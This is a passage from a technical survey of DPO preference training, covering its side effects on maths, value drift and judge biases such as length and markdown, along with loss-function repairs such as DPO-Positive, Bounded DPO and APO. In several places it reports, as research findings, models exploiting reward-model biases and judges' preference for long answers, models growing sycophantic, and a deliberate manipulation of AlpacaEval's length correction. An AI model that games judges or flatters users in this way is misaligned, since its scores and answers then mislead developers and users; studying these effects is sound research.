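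However, online training did not prevent losses in other abilities. Online DPO on chat prompts alone cut the MATH-500 score from 47.4 to 35.0. This fall was larger than those in the offline GSM8K comparisons discussed earlier, though the tests differ. When the team mixed mathematics problems with the chat prompts, the score rose to 57.3 instead. Adding the problems did not reduce chat quality. The AlpacaEval score, judged by GPT-4o, was 65.6 after mixed training and 62.8 after chat training alone.

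This comparison is the clearest evidence that the content of the training data can cause a loss in mathematics. Both runs used the same starting model, the DPO loss and fresh answers, but the mixed run added new problems and a reliable check on their answers. The order of training also mattered. The MATH-500 score was 33.3 when mathematics training came before chat training and 54.7 when chat came first.

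Two other comparisons give mixed support for online training. Dang and colleagues found that RLOO beat DPO with every mixture of languages they tried, but RLOO differs from DPO both in its loss and in training on newly generated answers. Zhang and colleagues found online DPO slightly worse than offline DPO. They tested it only in Danish, with 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and suggest that the model had begun to exploit biases in the reward model.

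### Different losses on the same pairs

Some preference losses may still cause larger side effects than others. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Value Drifts* by training models on fixed preference data with PPO, DPO and SimPO. SimPO drops the reference model, corrects for answer length and adds a target margin between the two responses.

The team asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics, such as immigration and abortion. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral, and the team tracked how the average probability of each stance changed. SFT had a large and rapid effect. On immigration, for instance, SFT on conversations between users and ChatGPT raised Llama 3 3B's probability of answering neutrally by 0.38.

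Preference training on two standard datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's HH-RLHF, usually changed the models' stances less. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the data, because the chosen and rejected responses differed mostly in style and seldom in values. Some of the changes were substantial, although they describe them as minimal. On climate change, training on UltraFeedback raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.20 with PPO and 0.27 with SimPO, compared with 0.01 with DPO.

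They then built pairs of answers that expressed very different values. For each of 9,453 prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct wrote one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. When the supporting answer was always the chosen response, the three methods had very different effects on Llama 3 3B's views on immigration.

| Method | Change in the probability of a supportive answer |
|---|---|
| PPO | 0.00 |
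| SimPO | +0.15 |
| DPO | +0.53 |

The loss clearly made a difference here, because DPO and SimPO used the same preference pairs. Bhatia and colleagues think SimPO changed the model less because its updates shrink once the model reaches the target margin. The PPO result is harder to interpret because PPO trains on the model's own new answers, so both the loss and the training answers changed. The team attributes PPO's stability to its explicit KL penalty, and a weaker penalty did allow larger changes.

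The losses rank differently on other side effects. SimPO changed Llama 3's views on immigration less than DPO did, but with UltraFeedback it changed the model's views on climate change more, and it made Olmo 3 more sycophantic. The effect of a contrastive loss depends on its settings and on the preference pairs used in training, so a developer cannot identify a safer loss from a single comparison.

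## Whether the gains are in ability or in what judges like

DPO's contrastive loss magnifies any difference between chosen and rejected responses, including features, such as length, that judges favour for poor reasons. Much of the evidence that DPO improves instruction following comes from judge models, so some of the improvement may reflect their preferences. DPO usually raises scores for open-ended chat, but its effect on precise instruction following is small and sometimes negative. Mathematics tests, which are scored without a judge model, show that DPO can also improve ability.

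### Constraints that a program can check

Ettinger and colleagues give Olmo 3's scores on IFEval and IFBench, the two tests of precise instruction following, after SFT, DPO and RLVR.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| 7B Think | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 | 30.0 → 28.3 → 41.6 |
| 32B Think | 83.7 → 82.3 → 89.0 | 37.0 → 34.4 → 47.6 |
| 7B Instruct | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.8 | 27.4 → 29.3 → 32.3 |
| 32B Instruct | 87.7 → 87.3 → 88.8 | 29.7 → 36.3 → 39.7 |

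DPO lowered the IFEval and IFBench scores of both Think models, while their AlpacaEval scores rose from 43.9 to 50.6 at 7B and from 69.1 to 78.6 at 32B. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that the models had become better at following instructions. The Instruct models improved on IFBench, most clearly at 32B, but barely changed on IFEval, where repeated runs of the same model have a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. The size of the 32B Think model's fall on IFEval is uncertain, because another table by the same team shows a drop from 83.9 to 80.6.

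The answers used for training may explain the Think models' declines better than the DPO loss function does. When the team gave a 7B Think model more SFT on Qwen3-32B's answers, its IFEval score fell from 79.7 to 76.0. DPO with the same answers as chosen responses caused a similar drop, to 75.2. For prompts with constraints, the model's original SFT data included only answers that a program had confirmed as correct. The team did not check the chosen responses this way, and Qwen3-32B scores 87.4 on IFEval, so some of its answers probably broke the constraints.

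The preference pairs should still have favoured following instructions overall, since Qwen3-0.6B, which wrote the rejected responses, scores only 62.3. If the two models succeed independently at those rates, only the chosen response follows the instructions in about 33% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in about 8%. But only about 11% of the prompts came from sets written to test precise instruction following, so most pairs trained the model on something else.

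Tests of different preference data on a 7B Instruct model show how loosely the two kinds of instruction following are connected.

| Preference data for DPO | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (SFT only) | 83.2 | 23.8 |
| Data from the older OLMo 2 | 84.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-judged pairs, first version | 80.8 | 47.5 |
| GPT-judged pairs, with the worst answer rejected | 82.3 | 47.0 |
| Delta-learning pairs | 78.6 | 46.1 |
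| Delta-learning and GPT-judged pairs | 83.0 | 49.8 |

Every dataset raised the AlpacaEval score by at least 11 points. Only the OLMo 2 data raised the IFEval score, and that dataset produced the smallest gain on AlpacaEval.

RLVR trains precise instruction following directly, using a program that gives an answer a reward of 1 if it meets every constraint in the prompt and 0 otherwise. Some of the training constraints came from IFEval, so the rise on IFBench, whose test constraints were new to the models, is better evidence of a general skill. DPO contributed little to this skill. After 1,000 steps of RLVR, the 7B Think model scored 82.8 on IFEval starting from SFT and 82.3 starting from DPO.

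Precise instruction following can also improve while chat performance declines. Reinforcement learning on IFEval constraints alone raised IFEval scores but lowered AlpacaEval scores. A program that only counts words gives full marks to a useless answer of the right length. Training on a mixture of tasks, with a judge model scoring the chat answers, reached a similar IFEval score and kept the AlpacaEval score high.

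Mixing tasks did not remove the conflict entirely. The team later extended the 32B Think model's mixed training from 750 to 2,300 steps. Its IFEval score rose from 89.0 to 93.8 and its IFBench score from 47.6 to 68.1, but its AlpacaEval score fell from 74.2 to 69.1, the same as after SFT.

### Why DPO makes answers longer

People and judge models often prefer longer answers, and DPO can turn a slight preference for length into a strong tendency to write long answers. Suppose a judge comparing two equally good answers chooses the one that is 100 tokens longer 52.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a reward difference of 0.1. The formula for the best model then multiplies the odds of the longer answer relative to the shorter one by $e^{0.1/\beta}$, which is about 1.2 when $\beta = 0.5$, 2.7 when $\beta = 0.1$ and 7.4 when $\beta = 0.05$.

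Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested those three values of $\beta$ on the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They used two sets of human preferences in which the chosen responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in Anthropic's conversations and 37.9 against 35.2 in summaries of Reddit posts. After DPO, the model wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and lower values of $\beta$ produced longer answers, as the formula predicts.

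Much of the problem arose on answers outside the training data. Park and colleagues found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length for responses in the dataset, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward for the trained model's own answers. Ordinary DPO never scores new answers during training, so nothing corrected the model as its answers grew longer than any it had learned from.

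Their remedy is to subtract a penalty of $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Write $|y|$ for the number of tokens in an answer. Solving for the reward as before gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

The term with $Z(x)$ cancels again, and the loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log\sigma\big(m_\theta + \alpha(|y_w|-|y_l|)\big)\Big]$$

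With the extra term, length accounts for part of each preference, so the model learns less from pairs in which the chosen response is longer. With $\alpha = 0.01$, the weight on a pair's gradient starts at 0.38 if the chosen response is 50 tokens longer and at 0.62 if it is 50 tokens shorter. In ordinary DPO it starts at 0.5 in both cases.

The length penalty made answers much shorter without significantly changing how often GPT-4 preferred them to the dataset's chosen responses. Park and colleagues also compared models trained with the penalty and a low $\beta$ to models trained with ordinary DPO and a high $\beta$. At the same average answer length, the penalised models' win rates were close to 20% higher in dialogue and 15% higher in summarisation. Length therefore cannot explain everything the models learned from DPO.

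The penalty also changed how training progressed. In dialogue, ordinary DPO nearly doubled the length of answers within the first tenth of a pass through the data, and its win rate peaked at that point. The penalised model kept improving for two passes and finished with a higher win rate and answers just over half as long. Park and colleagues suspect that ordinary DPO quickly learns to exploit the judge's preference for longer answers and then fails to learn subtler features of good answers. This may explain why Rafailov and colleagues saw performance slip late in their dialogue training. But the evidence comes from one small model and two datasets.

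The gains of the larger Tülu 2 models also came with longer answers. Ivison and colleagues report the average length of the AlpacaEval answers before and after DPO but do not state the unit.

| Model | Answer length | Gain on AlpacaEval | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 1,248 → 1,437 | +11.2 | 6.30 → 6.27 |
| 13B | 1,034 → 1,414 | +10.6 | 6.70 → 7.00 |
| 70B | 1,011 → 1,414 | +8.5 | 7.49 → 7.89 |

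This version of AlpacaEval did not correct for length, so some of the gain may come from longer answers. At 7B, the MT-Bench score did not rise. Yet the AlpacaEval gain was largest at 7B, where length grew least, so length is unlikely to explain all of it, although the larger models also had less room to improve. The preference data alone does not determine how much length grows. Zephyr, a 7B model trained with DPO on the same dataset, wrote answers with an average length of 2,721, almost twice Tülu 2's.

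Preference pairs can favour length even when no judge ranks them, because larger models tend to write longer answers. In a fifth of Olmo 3's unfiltered delta-learning pairs, the chosen response was at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected one, compared with 538 for GPT-judged pairs. The Olmo 3 team countered this by filtering its chat data for length. This made the model more concise, and team members almost always preferred it in informal tests.

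### How AlpacaEval corrects for length

AlpacaEval consists of 805 requests, and version 2 uses GPT-4 Turbo as the baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed that length could easily change the result. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was told to be detailed.

Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, in which the probability that model $m$ beats the baseline on request $x$ is

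$$\sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m-\ell_b}{s}\right) + \psi_m\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's general quality relative to the baseline, and $\psi_m\gamma_x$ adjusts for the request's difficulty. The middle term accounts for length, where $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them. The tanh function levels off, so making an already long answer longer has little further effect. To get the corrected win rate, AlpacaEval sets the length term to zero and averages the resulting probabilities over all requests.

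Suppose the quality and difficulty terms add up to −0.4, $\phi_m$ is 0.8 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then about 0.61, and the model has a 55% chance of winning. Without that term, its chance is 40%.

After the correction, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% between the concise and detailed answers. Across 38 models, the rankings' correlation with those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers to their own questions, rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though an improvement of this size could be chance ($p = 0.07$). Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places. For example, a Mistral model that combined DPO with choosing the best of 16 answers fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about half as long, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%.

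The length correction can fail when nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, which DPO makes more likely. The regression then has almost no shorter answers to use in estimating the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, the 2024 paper behind the variant of DPO used for SmolLM3, suggests that this may have distorted some of its own results. Dubois and colleagues showed that the correction can also be manipulated deliberately. They cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, but a simple version of the correction raised it to 25.9%. The published version includes a safeguard that reduces the corrected figure to 12.2%.

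The Olmo 3 scores above are already corrected for length. Its Instruct models gained more than 20 points on AlpacaEval after DPO, and the team had removed pairs with large length gaps from the chat data used in that training. Length is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain, but judges also reward other superficial features.

### Formatting, tone and newer judges

In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) gave five judge models pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and the other with markdown formatting such as headings and bullet points. An unbiased judge would call each pair a tie. The score for formatting bias is the share of verdicts for the markdown answer minus the share for the plain one. Soumik scored length bias the same way, using pairs with one answer expanded to about 2.8 times the length of the other.

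| Judge | Bias towards markdown | Bias towards the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People preferred markdown much less strongly than most of the judges did. On 30 of the formatting pairs, two annotators chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and the other four judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. The human sample is small, but a gap that wide suggests that most of these judges were rewarding more than readability.

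Geng and colleagues' experiment with bold headings showed that DPO can amplify a preference for formatting as readily as one for length. AlpacaEval's length correction does not cover formatting, although Dubois and colleagues point out that the same regression could include it. The Olmo 3 scores therefore do not show how much of the gain in chat came from better content rather than better presentation. Delta-learning pairs raised AlpacaEval scores without any judge ranking the answers, so DPO can improve these scores without learning from a judge's rankings. But the larger model's answers, which these pairs treat as the better ones, may also look more polished, so DPO could still have learned a style that judges like.

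Different generations of judge models prefer different answers, so a gain measured with one judge may disappear with another. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) compared GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o with five models from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They added padding to one of two answers to mathematics and science questions. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answers, but all five newer judges marked them down, sometimes enough to reject the better answer. Beyond the changes expected by chance, swapping the order of two answers changed at most 6% of the newer judges' verdicts, compared with 37% and 21% for the two older judges.

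The newer judges reacted as strongly as the older ones to emotional tone and to citations. Lukassen and colleagues told every judge to compare answers on criteria such as accuracy and helpfulness, but rewriting the better answer in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone still often changed the verdict. Some of these reactions may be reasonable, because the citations were invented and the rewriting may also have made answers less clear.

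### Gains that need no judge

Mathematics tests avoid most of these problems. A program compares the final answer with a known solution, so a judge's taste cannot affect the score. DPO raised the 7B Think model's score on AIME 2024 from 69.6 to 74.6, and repeated runs of that test differ by only about 0.5 points. On OMEGA, another set of mathematics problems, the score rose from 37.8 to 40.5 at 7B and from 43.1 to 45.2 at 32B.

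A model can still score higher only because it has become more consistent on problems it could already solve. Researchers test for this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, its expected pass@k is the average of $1-(1-p_i)^k$ over the problems.

Suppose a model solves one problem half the time and another a tenth of the time. Its pass@1 is 30%, and its pass@32 is about 98%. Training then makes it solve the first problem every time and the second never. Its pass@1 rises to 50%, but its pass@32 falls to 50%, a loss that pass@1 alone would not show.

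Ettinger and colleagues found no such loss in Olmo 3. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the Think model solved more problems after DPO than after SFT, whether it had one attempt or as many as 32, even though its predictions had become less varied. The team concludes that DPO not only made the model more reliable but also extended what it could solve.

That conclusion is reasonable for any practical number of attempts, but it does not prove that DPO taught the model to solve problems it could not solve before. If DPO raises the chance of solving a problem from 1% to 5% per attempt, the chance of solving it within 32 attempts rises from 28% to 81%, yet the SFT model could also have solved it with enough attempts. The improvement still helps users who cannot make hundreds of attempts.

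Some of the Instruct models' gain in mathematics probably came from writing longer answers, since the team's length filter reduced the gain. But answers do not score higher on these tests just for being longer. When the models write out more of their working, they get more answers correct, although the answers are slower and more expensive to produce.

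## Whether the side effects can be repaired

DPO can improve real abilities as well as chat scores, so many developers would rather repair its side effects than drop it. Repairs already mentioned include Llama 3's changes to the loss, filtering out similar pairs, length penalties and training on fresh answers. Developers can also change the loss in other ways, change the training schedule or average the weights of finished models. The repairs with the best evidence of keeping DPO's gains are adding a likelihood term for tasks where a program can check the answers, and continuing SFT alongside DPO. Several others work mainly by making training change the model less, which tends to reduce the gains too.

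### A likelihood term for chosen responses

The simplest repair is an SFT term on the chosen response like the one in Llama 3, also called a likelihood term. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, averaged it over the response's $|y_w|$ tokens and gave it a weight of $\alpha$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\,\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|}$$

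In the earlier worked example, the chosen response's log probability starts at −20 and either rises to −18 or falls to −24. Suppose that the response has 20 tokens.

| Weight $\alpha$ | Loss at the start | Chosen rises, rejected falls | Both fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain DPO) | 0.693 | 0.474 | 0.474 |
| 0.03 | 0.723 | 0.501 | 0.510 |
| 1 | 1.693 | 1.374 | 1.674 |

With a weight of 1, the loss barely improves when both responses become less likely, but with a weight of 0.03 the penalty for this is tiny.

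Pang and colleagues tested the term on reasoning problems with Llama-2-70B-Chat. For GSM8K, the model wrote 30 solutions to each training problem, and the team paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. After each round of training, the new model wrote the solutions for the next round. They repeated the experiment on the ARC-Challenge science questions and on MATH.

| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge | MATH |
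|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 77.8 | 12.5 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions | 65.2 | 79.8 | 16.8 |
| DPO | 61.8 | 82.8 | 12.4 |
| SFT on the chosen solutions, then DPO | 60.3 | 83.5 | 10.5 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, first round | 73.1 | 84.8 | 17.7 |
| DPO with the likelihood term, last round | 81.6 | 86.7 | 20.8 |

On the same preference pairs, adding the likelihood term to DPO raised its GSM8K score by 11 points and turned a slight loss on MATH into a gain. Running SFT before DPO did not have the same effect, so the term had to be applied during preference training. SFT alone was also less effective, perhaps because it made the rejected solutions more likely along with the chosen ones. On GSM8K, the chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the term.

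These models trained on the same kinds of problem as those in the tests, so the experiment does not show whether the term protects abilities outside the training data. Pang and colleagues also doubt that the result carries over to pairs written by other models. The term may be unnecessary even with a model's own answers if they are recent enough, since Lanchantin and colleagues found no benefit from it in online mathematics training. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) still recommends the term for reasoning, on the grounds that DPO can teach a model to tell good solutions from bad ones without teaching it to write good ones.

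The benefit for chat was much smaller in a February 2026 experiment. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* reports a test of five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 on a Llama 3 8B model, and 0.03 gave the best AlpacaEval result. The length-corrected win rate rose from 24.3% to 26.1%, but the uncorrected rate stayed at 21.9%. The researchers chose the weight by its chat score, so 0.03 may not be the best setting for protecting mathematics.

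Giving the likelihood term a heavy weight can also cause problems. DPO's gradient on a pair shrinks as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, but the likelihood term keeps raising the probability of the chosen response. In *Rethinking DPO*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with half a billion parameters for 100 passes over a small sample of UltraFeedback. With a weight of 1, the probability of the chosen responses rose towards 100%, and the model moved far from its reference model.

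Cho and colleagues calculate that with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$, the likelihood term pushes the chosen response up at least ten times as hard as DPO does. This holds if the term sums over tokens. If it averages over them, as in Pang and colleagues' version, its push on a 200-token answer is $1/200 = 0.005$, a tenth of DPO's initial push of 0.05. Comparing the term's weight across studies therefore requires knowing each study's $\beta$ and whether it summed or averaged over tokens.

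The term can also work against changes that DPO needs to make. Suppose SFT has already taught the reference model to produce answers exactly as often as they appear among the chosen responses. The average change in the log probability of those responses is then

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta\big) \le 0$$

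Any change in the model's probabilities makes this average negative. *From r to Q* (2024) concludes that chosen responses can be expected to become less likely when DPO follows SFT on those responses. In *AIPO* (2024), a variant of DPO improved even though both chosen and rejected responses became less likely, but its developers still added a likelihood term for stability. A likelihood term is most useful when the exact chosen answer matters, as in a mathematical solution, and less useful when many other answers would be just as good.

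### DPO-Positive and bounded losses

DPO-Positive acts only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Its developers had noticed, as Hu and colleagues explain, that DPO could lose accuracy on pairs that differ by only a few edits. The loss subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO-Positive}} = -\log\sigma\Big(m_\theta - \lambda\max\big(0,\,-\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big)\Big)$$

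In the worked example, if both responses become less likely, the chosen response's implicit reward is −0.4. With $\lambda = 5$, the penalty is 2, and the loss rises from 0.693 to 1.70. If the chosen response becomes more likely instead, there is no penalty and the loss is the same as in DPO.

Once the penalty applies, training pushes the chosen response up $1+\lambda$ times as hard as it pushes the rejected one down, which can raise the rejected response too. In the earlier example with gradients $g_w = (1,0)$ and $g_l = (2,1)$, a plain DPO step changed the log probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses by −1 and −3. With $\lambda = 5$, the step is $6g_w - g_l = (4,-1)$, which changes them by +4 and +7. The chosen response becomes more likely, but the rejected one gains more, so the gap between them narrows. When two answers are very similar, the penalty can therefore undo some of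 what the model learned from DPO.

Cho and colleagues object that DPO-Positive still lets the loss approach zero by making the rejected response less likely. With $\lambda = 5$, if the chosen response's log probability falls by 4, a fall of 24 in the rejected response's log probability is enough to keep the loss from rising above its starting value. In their small artificial test, DPO-Positive stopped the chosen answers from becoming less likely but barely made them more likely, and some answers outside the data still gained probability.

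Their alternative, Bounded DPO, replaces the rejected response's probability in the loss with a mixture of the trained and reference models' probabilities:

$$\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x) = \lambda\,\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) + (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

However far training suppresses the rejected response, this mixture cannot fall below $(1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$. For a single pair, as long as the loss has not risen above its starting value,

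$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{mix}}(y_l \mid x)} \ge \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \ge (1-\lambda)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, the chosen response can lose at most half its probability, whereas in the worked example it became 55 times less likely. This limit is not guaranteed for every pair in a full dataset, because the average loss can fall while the loss on one pair rises.

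Cho and colleagues compared the losses on Qwen2.5 models, using UltraFeedback for the IFEval tests and a reasoning dataset for GSM8K.

| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.3 | 72.7 | 27.5 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 26.0 | 73.5 | 26.9 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.5 | 72.5 | 29.0 |
| Bounded DPO | 27.2 | 74.3 | 30.0 |

Each result comes from one training run, and the limited number of questions alone makes the scores uncertain by about two points on IFEval and one on GSM8K. The results are therefore only weak evidence of a small benefit from DPO-Positive and Bounded DPO. The likelihood term did not help on GSM8K here, although it did in Pang and colleagues' much larger model.

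*Boosting Direct Preference Optimization with Penalization* (2026) introduces a different method from DPO-Positive, though both are abbreviated DPOP. It keeps the original DPO loss and adds a penalty on a generated response outside the preference pair, whereas DPO-Positive's penalty is based on the chosen response.

### Anchored preference optimisation

A likelihood term assumes that the chosen response is worth imitating. If the model already writes better answers, making the chosen response more likely could do harm. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* therefore proposes two losses, one for each situation:

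$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}} = -\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) + \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-down}} = \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)\big) - \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

APO-zero raises the likelihood of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, which suits chosen responses that are better than the model's own. APO-down lowers both likelihoods, the rejected one more, and suits chosen responses that are worse than the model's own. In the worked example, APO-zero's loss is slightly lower when the chosen response becomes more likely (−0.124) than when both responses become less likely (−0.112). APO-down's loss is much lower when both become less likely (−0.221) than when the chosen response becomes more likely (−0.073).

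The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four datasets with the same 32,000 prompts. They tested it on MixEval-Hard, which draws difficult questions with known answers from tests such as MATH, MMLU and DROP, so it partly measures the abilities that DPO might damage. They saved the model after each of 18 passes through the data. The table gives the change in score for the best saved version, then the average change across all 18.

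| Chosen and rejected responses | DPO | APO-zero | APO-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other models' answers, ranked by a judge | +1.10 / −0.74 | +0.80 / −1.99 | +2.70 / +0.64 |
| The model's own answers, ranked by a judge | +4.00 / +0.56 | +4.65 / +0.02 | +3.65 / +1.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's light revision over the model's own answer | +0.55 / −1.68 | +7.65 / +2.93 | −1.05 / −5.22 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer over the model's own | −5.00 / −6.94 | −1.70 / −2.72 | −6.50 / −12.51 |

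With lightly revised answers, APO-zero turned an average drop in score into a gain. But on a second set of MixEval-Hard questions, its advantage over DPO for the best version shrank from 7.1 points to 0.9. APO-down generally did best with other models' answers, about 80% of which came from models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The loss function therefore has to suit the data, and the wrong variant can do more harm than plain DPO.

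Changing the loss does not always help, as the last row shows. GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answers differed from the model's own in many irrelevant ways, and every contrastive loss lowered the average score, while SFT on the same answers raised it by 0.49 points. Anchoring also does not stop a model from learning unwanted differences in the data. When Blank and colleagues used these losses on Olmo 3's preference pairs, APO-zero made the model about as sycophantic as DPO did.

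A change to the loss function can also improve chat without repairing other abilities. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* proposes HyPO, which changes how DPO treats pairs where the reference model favours the rejected response. DPO pushes less hard on such a pair once the trained model favours the rejected response less than the reference model does, even if it still favours that response. HyPO instead treats the reference model as neutral on these pairs. This raised AlpacaEval scores for all four models in the study, but their GSM8K scores fell below their starting values. The Llama-3-Instruct model's GSM8K score fell from 74.8 to 70.3 with HyPO and to 73.5 with DPO.

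### NVIDIA's repairs in Nemotron-4

NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes these side effects in a much larger model. During DPO, the probability of both chosen and rejected responses fell steadily, even when the chosen ones were good. The model overfitted when trained for long, and a gain on one benchmark, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a loss on another, such as MMLU.

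NVIDIA's developers added an SFT term, kept only pairs with high-quality chosen responses and made one pass over 160,000 of them. They followed this with three rounds of a new method called reward-aware preference optimisation. DPO treats every pair alike, even when a rejected response is almost as good as the chosen one, so it can make a good answer much less likely for no good reason. The new method sets a target for the margin, using the difference between a reward model's scores for the two responses:

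$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(b)\log\frac{\sigma(b)}{\sigma(m_\theta)} + \big(1-\sigma(b)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(b)}{1-\sigma(m_\theta)}, \qquad b = r^*(x,y_w)-r^*(x,y_l)$$

The gradient with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m_\theta)-\sigma(b)$, so training stops widening the margin once it reaches $b$ and narrows it if it goes further. For a pair with a reward difference of 0.5, the loss reaches zero at a margin of 0.5. The target limits how far the two responses separate but doesn't control which way they move, and in the worked example the margin reaches 0.5 both when the chosen response's probability rises and when it falls. NVIDIA kept a small SFT term in this stage too.

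| Test | SFT | + DPO with the SFT term | + one reward-aware round | + three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 |

The repaired DPO stage caused no large drop in scores, but it also raised them very little. Nearly all the improvement came in the reward-aware rounds. These rounds used 300,000 pairs and a looser quality filter, so the new loss function may not account for all of the improvement. The IFEval gain of 16.5 points in one round is especially hard to attribute to the loss function alone, because NVIDIA's preference data included instructions modelled on IFEval's, with a program to check the answers.

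### Lower learning rates and early stopping

Developers can also limit how far preference training moves the model by lowering the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. NVIDIA's developers searched for a DPO learning rate between $3\times10^{-8}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$. In the HyPO experiments, the DPO rate was 20 to 40 times lower than the SFT rate. These choices don't show how much a lower rate protects other abilities.

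Gentler training can help if the gain from DPO levels off while the harm accelerates. Let $t$ be the fraction of DPO's full change to the weights, and suppose the gain in chat is $1-(1-t)^2$ and the harm to another ability is $t^2$. Stopping at $t = 0.9$ keeps 99% of the gain and avoids 19% of the harm. Stopping at $t = 0.5$ keeps 75% of the gain and avoids 75% of the harm. But if gain and harm both grow in proportion to $t$, stopping early reduces both by the same percentage, so the trade-off doesn't improve.

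The MixEval-Hard results suggest that it matters when training stops. With the model's own answers, DPO's best version gained 4.00 points, but the average gain over 18 passes was only 0.56. That difference is much larger than the one between the best DPO and APO-zero versions. However, the best of 18 scores on the same test is partly luck. Pang and colleagues avoided that bias by using 1,000 held-out training problems to choose when to stop.

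Different abilities may also level off at different times, as chat and mathematics did in Olmo 3, so a developer needs to track several of them to choose a good stopping point.

### Training on both objectives together

A model can also lose what SFT taught it because DPO does not train on the SFT examples. In *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024) argue that training on one objective after the other gradually erases progress on the first. DPO's reference model does not prevent this, because the preference data may differ greatly from the SFT data.

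Suppose a model has one weight $\theta$, with an SFT loss of $\theta^2$ and a preference loss of $(\theta-1)^2$. SFT moves the weight to 0, and a long preference stage then moves it to 1, where the two losses average 0.5. Training on both losses at once would settle at $\theta = 0.5$, where they average 0.25.

Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets, DPO followed by SFT never reaches the best balance between the two losses, however long each stage lasts. The usual order is SFT followed by DPO, which the proof does not cover, and the proof does not show how common such datasets are.

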